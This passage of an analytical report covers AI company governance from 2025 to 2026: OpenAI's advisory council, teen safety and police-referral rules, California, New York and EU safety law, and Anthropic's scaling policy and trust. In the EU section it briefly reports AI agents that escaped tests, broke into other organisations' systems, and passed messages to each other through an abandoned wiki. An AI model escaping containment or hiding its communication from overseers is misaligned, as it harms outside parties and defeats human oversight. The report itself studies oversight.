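On October 14, 2025, OpenAI announced a council of outside researchers and clinicians in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Its members would meet with the company regularly and help define healthy interactions with AI. Some had already advised on parental controls, influencing which features came first and how OpenAI worded notices to parents. OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make."

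Hours after that arrangement began, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, which surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council's eight members later warned unanimously that the feature could make people emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to use it. OpenAI kept developing the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which cited reporting by the Wall Street Journal. At one point the company's age check mistook about 12% of underage users for adults.

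In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely to work on other products first, though it said at the time that the feature was still coming. It also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems. The council may have contributed to those concerns but couldn't have forced the delay. Google's external advisers had no veto in 2019 either. OpenAI's council has lasted much longer than Google's and has had some influence on details. That may be the most advisers can expect when the chief executive announces a product before asking them.

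In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI automatically places users in it if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, so the protections no longer depend on a parent. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published by Common Sense Media, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky welcomed the idea but asked for evidence that it worked. The nonprofit, which had helped OpenAI develop the parental controls a year earlier, then tested the teen version and found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

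### When to tell the police

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a system flagged conversations in which a user appeared to be planning violence against others. People reviewed these conversations, and the company could contact the police if a reviewer found an imminent threat.

The difficulty is mostly scale. Suppose 80 of 800 million users, or one in ten million, are planning an attack. An excellent detector might flag 90% of them and only one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would then flag 72 planners and about 80,000 other people, so roughly one flag in 1,100 would be correct. Human reviewers have to find the planners among novelists, frightened people and angry people who will never hurt anyone. If reviewers report too readily, police will turn up at the homes of innocent users, but if they wait for a stated target and date, they will miss planners who never write these down.

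In June 2025, OpenAI's system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian ChatGPT user who had described gun violence scenarios over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police. Some urged it, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account for violating its rules but saw no credible and imminent plan for violence. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

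Two weeks later, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety staff and threatened to legislate if the company didn't quickly improve its procedures (Reuters, *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures*, 2026). In a letter to the ministers on February 26, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company had loosened its criteria for reporting accounts "several months ago" (O'Leary, 2026). A user no longer had to mention a target, means and timing, and mental health and behavioural experts now helped with hard cases. She said OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

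OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed. The date matters because, if OpenAI changed them before the shooting, it had a rule that called for reporting this user but had not applied it to cases it had already closed. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked the company in March to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year.

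Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The provincial premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Fortune, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town*, 2026). OpenAI then published its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). An automated system flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. OpenAI did not name the person who makes this final decision, over which management and some staff had disagreed in 2025.

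Solomon and Altman had reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic. This would have moved part of the decision outside the company, but the procedure OpenAI published in April does not include it. The clinic also pointed out that limiting young people's access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour.

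### The October 2026 announcement

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. It promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI is also changing ChatGPT to give all users less detail about past mass attacks, give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and be able to end chats with people who fixate on violence. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

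OpenAI's total of over 200 law enforcement referrals is hard to interpret by itself. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of referrals that led to charges. It also did not promise to include these figures in coming reports. OpenAI does publish an exact count of its reports of suspected child exploitation, which its *Trust & transparency* page lists as 126,597 for the first half of 2026.

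One of OpenAI's two examples of a useful referral also shows how reporting people can harm them. A Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody over conversations with ChatGPT about killing his son and attacking police officers. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo found nothing in the announcement about how often referrals are mistaken.

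Courts have revealed more about the Tumbler Ridge shooting than OpenAI has. Witnesses to the shooting filed 30 new lawsuits in September after OpenAI withdrew from mediation, according to Eby (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). On December 3, a California judge ordered most of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations unsealed over OpenAI's objections (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Conversations about weapons and explosives remain sealed for now. The rest will let outsiders judge what OpenAI's reviewers could have seen, which no safety report has made possible so far.

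### Changing the tests or changing who decides

| Case | Who approved | What the company changed | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI, which named nobody | Behaviour problems can block a launch; new sycophancy tests | Published scores, but not launch decisions |
| Gemini's images | Unknown | Limits on images of people; a promised new launch process | The limits |
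| Meta's chatbot standards | Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist | Removed passages; restrictions for teenagers | How the chatbots behave |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Unknown | Removed the faulty instructions | Published prompts |
| Grok's images, 2026 | Unknown | Restrictions on editing photos of real people | How the tool behaves |
| ChatGPT users in distress | No single decision | New tests, parental controls, a teen version, an advisory council | Published scores and outside tests |
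| Threats of violence | Management, against some employees' advice | Looser criteria for contacting police; experts advise | One quarterly total, and court records |

Most of these companies changed what they test or what their products are allowed to do. These changes are quick and often the right fix. They also take no power away from anyone, which may be part of their appeal. A new sycophancy test will probably catch the next sycophantic model, but it won't catch a fault that nobody has thought to measure. In April 2025, only the testers' impressions could have caught such a fault.

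Changes to who makes decisions were rarer and vaguer. xAI made the most specific one, a promise to review prompt edits, but another incident followed within two months. OpenAI gave testers' concerns more weight but did not give testers a vote, and it brought in outside experts only to advise on decisions about well-being and threats. At Meta, many people had already signed the standards, so requiring more signatures would have been a poor remedy.

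Borrowing particular rules from the companies' safety frameworks, such as naming the person who accepts the risk and recording any objections, is easier to justify than bringing all such cases under the frameworks. The frameworks do at least assign decisions to someone, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group couldn't study every change to a chatbot's tone as carefully as it should study a possible bioweapon, and it might start approving things by habit. These everyday launches also happen often enough to show how a company treats a tester who says that something feels wrong, whereas a framework for catastrophes may go years without a comparable test.

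## Legal duties on internal oversight, 2025 to 2026

In 2024, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little beyond bad publicity. By December 2026, some of these voluntary promises had become legally binding. OpenAI had made commitments to two state attorneys general, California's law on safety frameworks was in force, New York's was about to take effect, and the European Union could fine the developers of the most powerful models. Lawmakers still let each company design its own oversight structure. The main requirements were that the company describe that structure publicly, follow it and report serious incidents.

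### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, so the company could not easily restructure its business without the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI states that its beneficiaries are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in California.

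OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

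The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains Bonta's conditions. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it. Jennings secured nearly the same commitments.

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against the public purpose. But on safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". They therefore have to ignore the financial cost of a delay when they decide whether a model is safe enough.

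It would be hard to prove that a director had broken this rule, because someone who wants to launch for commercial reasons can usually argue that the model will benefit humanity. The rule's scope is also unclear. It covers everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does, but a launch date that never reaches the committee could be treated as an ordinary business matter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who have followed the restructuring closely, noted that OpenAI had not published its interpretation of "safety and security".

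### The Safety and Security Committee's legal powers

When OpenAI made the SSC independent in 2024, it was unclear whether the committee could delay a release over the objections of the other directors. OpenAI's agreement with California mostly settles this. The SSC, a committee of the nonprofit rather than the corporation, can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model is below every threshold that would normally block it.

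The corporation and the nonprofit also had to sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The phrase might mean that each launch needs the committee's consent, or only that the committee can intervene. OpenAI had to give the contract to Bonta's office but has not published it.

Kolter, who chairs the SSC, cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend all its meetings. He receives everything the corporation's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This right to information is an improvement on 2023, when OpenAI's directors learned of an unapproved test from a remark in a hallway, but it still depends on what management tells the corporation's directors.

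The nonprofit's board could also weaken the committee. It would have to notify the attorney general before making any material change to the SSC's authority, which would give the state time to respond, but the agreement does not require the state's consent.

On paper, the SSC can get plenty of help through the nonprofit. The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. However, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. Kolter testified in 2026 that the SSC had formally requested two delays, so it can act without such staff.

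### One set of directors on two boards

Apart from Kolter, every director of the nonprofit also sat on the corporation's board when the critics reported in September 2026. The nonprofit's directors appoint the corporation's board, so they choose themselves and would have to vote on their own removal.

Both attorneys general required OpenAI to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. In September OpenAI had not yet named one, and the two directors who joined in July sat on both boards. A second such director would help Kolter, the first, but the two would still be a small minority on the nonprofit's board.

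Some overlap between the boards is useful because directors who attend the corporation's meetings know its plans. A fully separate board could end up as poorly informed as the one that dismissed Altman. But with overlap, the same person has to consider revenue when approving a budget and disregard it when judging a model's safety. The agreement addresses this with annual training on the two sets of duties, given by the corporation's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

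### California's SB 53

OpenAI's agreements bind only OpenAI, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

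The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the large developers it covers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure people follow these procedures. The law does not specify who must make these decisions, so a company could leave them all to its chief executive and still comply.

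The law affects internal oversight mainly through its penalties. *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2025) sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The state can therefore enforce a promise in that framework, such as "the board reviews every release". Companies also have a reason to promise less, because a precise rule is much easier to break than a vague one.

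A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is better than allowing unannounced changes, but a company can still loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change afterwards.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially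 higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. Most of the everyday harms from chatbots in 2025 and 2026 would not qualify.

SB 53 goes further than most safety frameworks on internal deployment. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The summaries are confidential, so they inform officials but not the public.

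The law also forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. This may not cover a product engineer who notices the same problem. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, so directors can learn of problems without relying on the chief executive. The state's attorney general will publish anonymised annual reports based on these disclosures, according to the National Law Review.

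### New York's RAISE Act and the federal challenge

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The duties on governance and changes to frameworks are almost the same, but developers have less time to report incidents. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has occurred or knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition stops a developer from delaying the deadline by keeping its investigation open.

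A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act. Large developers must file a statement with it naming their main owners and three contacts for the state's questions. The contacts need not have any say over releases. The act does not protect employees who report problems, so staff in New York would have to rely on other laws.

Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original act allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

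Both states face opposition from the White House. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and in late October 2026, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still listed New York's framework requirement as taking effect on January 1. If equivalent federal rules on incident reports appear, New York's act allows the state office to let developers follow those instead, provided they send New York a copy.

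### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

In Europe, the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice gives the details, and a company that doesn't sign it must show another way of meeting the same duties.

The Code covers internal roles in more detail than either American law. Signatories are expected to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, supporting and independently checking risk work. The Code's longest reporting deadline is 15 days, for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

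| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |
| Internal responsibility | Company describes its governance practices | Same, plus named contacts for the state | Code assigns types of responsibility and asks for independent oversight |
| First incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
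| Staff who report | Protection for employees in risk roles; anonymous channel | No section on this | Code asks signatories not to retaliate; the EU's whistleblower directive also applies |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with annual sales of $20 billion would risk a fine of up to $1 million for one violation in California and up to $600 million in the EU. The Californian fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a major launch, so it will probably influence companies more through publicity and legal advice than through the money.

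### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet these laws. It serves as OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework OpenAI must keep under the EU Code.

OpenAI divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, while OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees severe risks for EU purposes. OpenAI does not explain what this board can do if it disagrees with a release that executives in San Francisco have approved. The board may have real authority under Irish company law, but the framework describes no procedure for using it. The framework also leaves the details of how OpenAI decides on releases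 to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework.

Several people and groups can propose changes to the new framework: the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chiefs of information security and compliance, the general counsel, and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. Staff then present material changes to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes a changelog with justifications within 30 days of the update. The framework doesn't specify who gives final approval or whether either board can reject a change. Lawyers are a sensible choice for tracking legal requirements, but they may know less than the SAG about whether a deleted test was detecting problems.

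### Is the legal version weaker?

Not For Private Gain called the new framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. It compared the new framework with the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which required OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reached a Critical threshold until adequate safeguards were in place. The new framework has no equivalent rule. It also covers internal deployment only in some cases, defines the SAG's role less clearly, and says that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside testers, whereas the earlier version committed OpenAI to working with them.

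OpenAI (2026), by contrast, wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law, while the new framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. On this account, OpenAI has withdrawn nothing, and a reader should read the two documents together.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because the dispute is mostly about which promises a regulator can enforce. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the framework it published under SB 53. The state would have a harder case if OpenAI ignored a stricter rule that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. It could argue that the SB 53 framework incorporates the Preparedness Framework by referring to it, or it could use SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. That ban exempts reasonable statements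 made in good faith.

The new framework is also broader in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. Its definition of severe harm starts at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the level in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. So "watered-down" fairly describes what OpenAI must do when a model reaches the highest risk level, but not which risks it must consider.

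### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had reached the internet during tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on July 31.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it demanded information on safety, cybersecurity and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the developers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins.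 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

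### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He called it a stretch to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

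An unnamed Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

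Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better, at least for a model that nobody outside the company has used. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. The official's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since it makes no difference to the people whose systems an agent breaks into whether the agent is on sale. Under that reading, however, a company would have no duty under the Act to contain a model in testing until the containment failed. The exemption would be harder to claim for tests on models already on the market, so the answer may depend on the model.

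Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy argues that the gap is built into the law, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, he wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents in these tests, perhaps through the Code or new guidance. He points out that independent accident investigation in aviation covers test flights as well as commercial ones.

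In a separate case, it was unclear which of the Code's reporting deadlines applied. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents had used an abandoned German wiki to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The deadlines depend on the type of harm, and nobody had shown any measurable harm. The Commission would not disclose when OpenAI had sent the report. A deadline also can't make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed, and in this case outside researchers had found the agents' messages.

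## Anthropic's policy and its trust, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on September 19, 2023. It also gave partial control of its board to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Since then, Anthropic has revised the policy eight times and sold shares to the public. It has explained most of the changes in writing, so outsiders can follow what happened to the original promise in hard cases.

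### The promise of 2023

The first version relied on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what models several generations away would need.

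Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the company's promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic therefore had to delay a model if its safeguards weren't ready. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), carried out the policy.

In a later review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that the rule would push its own teams to finish safeguards before a launch and that competitors would adopt similar rules. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic could also take the evidence to governments, which might then require every developer to act. Anthropic expected some of the higher safeguards to be too difficult for one company, so the plan depended on governments responding.

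### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but as it pointed out in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this legal form doesn't make its directors answerable to the public. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to fill that gap. The LTBT has five trustee seats, and the trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors. The number of directors they could elect rose gradually, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and they can now elect a majority of the board.

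Sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. This makes them more independent than the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whom the company's leadership appoints. But trustees serve one-year terms, so one who falls out with the others could soon lose the seat.

The trust's designers also allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

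The company's charter turned out to protect the trust fairly well. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* interprets the charter to mean that the trust's stock exists until the trust itself decides to convert it, and that Anthropic can't remove the trust's powers while the stock exists. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) also found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Any such mechanism must therefore be in the separate trust agreement, which is not public.

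In early October 2026 the trust controlled four of the board's seven seats and had filled three of them, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive could break a tie. As long as the trustees left the fourth seat empty, the trust's directors could therefore lose a three-to-three vote to the executive they oversaw, even if nobody amended the trust.

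### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new structure that would give its seven co-founders voting control over most matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company described the result in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on October 26. Its shares began trading on November 19, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (2026).

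| Share class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
| F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not elect | No |
| T, a single share | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
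| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

New share issues can't dilute the founders' 50.1% voting share. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' share ends once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

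Outside investors can therefore no longer outvote the founders, which removes one of the dangers that worried AI Lab Watch. But the founders gained the voting power that investors lost, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, a similar alliance of a chief executive and his staff defeated the directors without any special shares, after staff threatened to resign en masse. No voting rule would protect Anthropic's directors from the same threat.

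Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. In October its members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. The members have plenty of experience with institutions under pressure, but none is best known for work on AI safety, so they need good technical advice to challenge a risk assessment.

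Press accounts of the trust's power differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trustees can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be right, because the trustees mostly act through the directors they choose. The RSP also gives them two direct vetoes, one over certain Risk Reports and one over the choice of external reviewers.

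### The first revisions and the first hard decision

Version 2.0 of the RSP took effect on October 15, 2024. It introduced capability thresholds and separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards. It also added internal criticism and outside expert advice to the process and gave the RSO more duties. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests can miss new risks, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

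In its update log, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short during the first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

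Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk, and it promised to track its compliance better. It also relaxed the rules it had failed to meet. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The reason is plausible, and few companies publish such a list at all, but a company that sets its own deadlines will often find good reasons to extend the ones it misses.

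Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 31, 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

Version 2.2, released on May 14, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a widely shared trick for getting around its filters than through theft.

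The same month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. The argument about insiders is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the old one.

Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO made such decisions. Anthropic explains the reasoning but not who argued for what. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, though the tests did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. In cases like this, Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers, which are separate models that scan requests and answers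 for dangerous content and block it.

This is probably the best evidence that the original policy worked. Anthropic wrote that the need to comply had led it to develop better classifiers, and it did so with a reasonable amount of resources. Safeguards that take few resources are the easiest to require, so the decision doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if compliance had meant shelving a model for a year.

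### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on February 24, 2026, and gave three reasons.

The thresholds in Anthropic's policy were less clear than the company had expected. A model could come close to one without anyone being able to show that it had crossed it. Anthropic could respond to this uncertainty with caution internally, but saying that its model might be dangerous was a weak argument for asking governments and competitors to act.

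Governments had also moved slowly. Several had passed laws on transparency, but in Washington the emphasis had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

The remaining safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place. The research organisation RAND describes a security level, SL5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. RAND considers SL5 unachievable at present and thinks it will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic wrote that defining its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the policy's intent.

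Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out both for four thresholds. These concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. (An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.)

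Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ most clearly on automated research. It recommends that every developer at this threshold make a strong argument that nobody, including the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and show that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and search the logs for suspicious behaviour, test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its attacks on its own safeguards, and publish the findings with an outside review. This plan mostly consists of work to carry out rather than a result to demonstrate, so Anthropic could complete all of it and still be unable to show that its models were safe.

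The company also has to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on. It calls these goals ambitious but not binding, and it promises to avoid weakening a goal merely because it can't reach it. One goal was to build an internal method that found ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company finished this work on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

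A few firm commitments remain, but they depend on competitors. They mainly concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it loses its lead.
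- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

OpenAI's adjustment clause lets it relax its safeguards when a competitor is careless, whereas Anthropic's commitments require it to be careful when it is clearly ahead or when everyone else is careful. In the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless, neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases those commitments don't cover.

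### How the company approves a Risk Report

The new policy's main document is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Approval takes five steps, although the last is only sometimes necessary:

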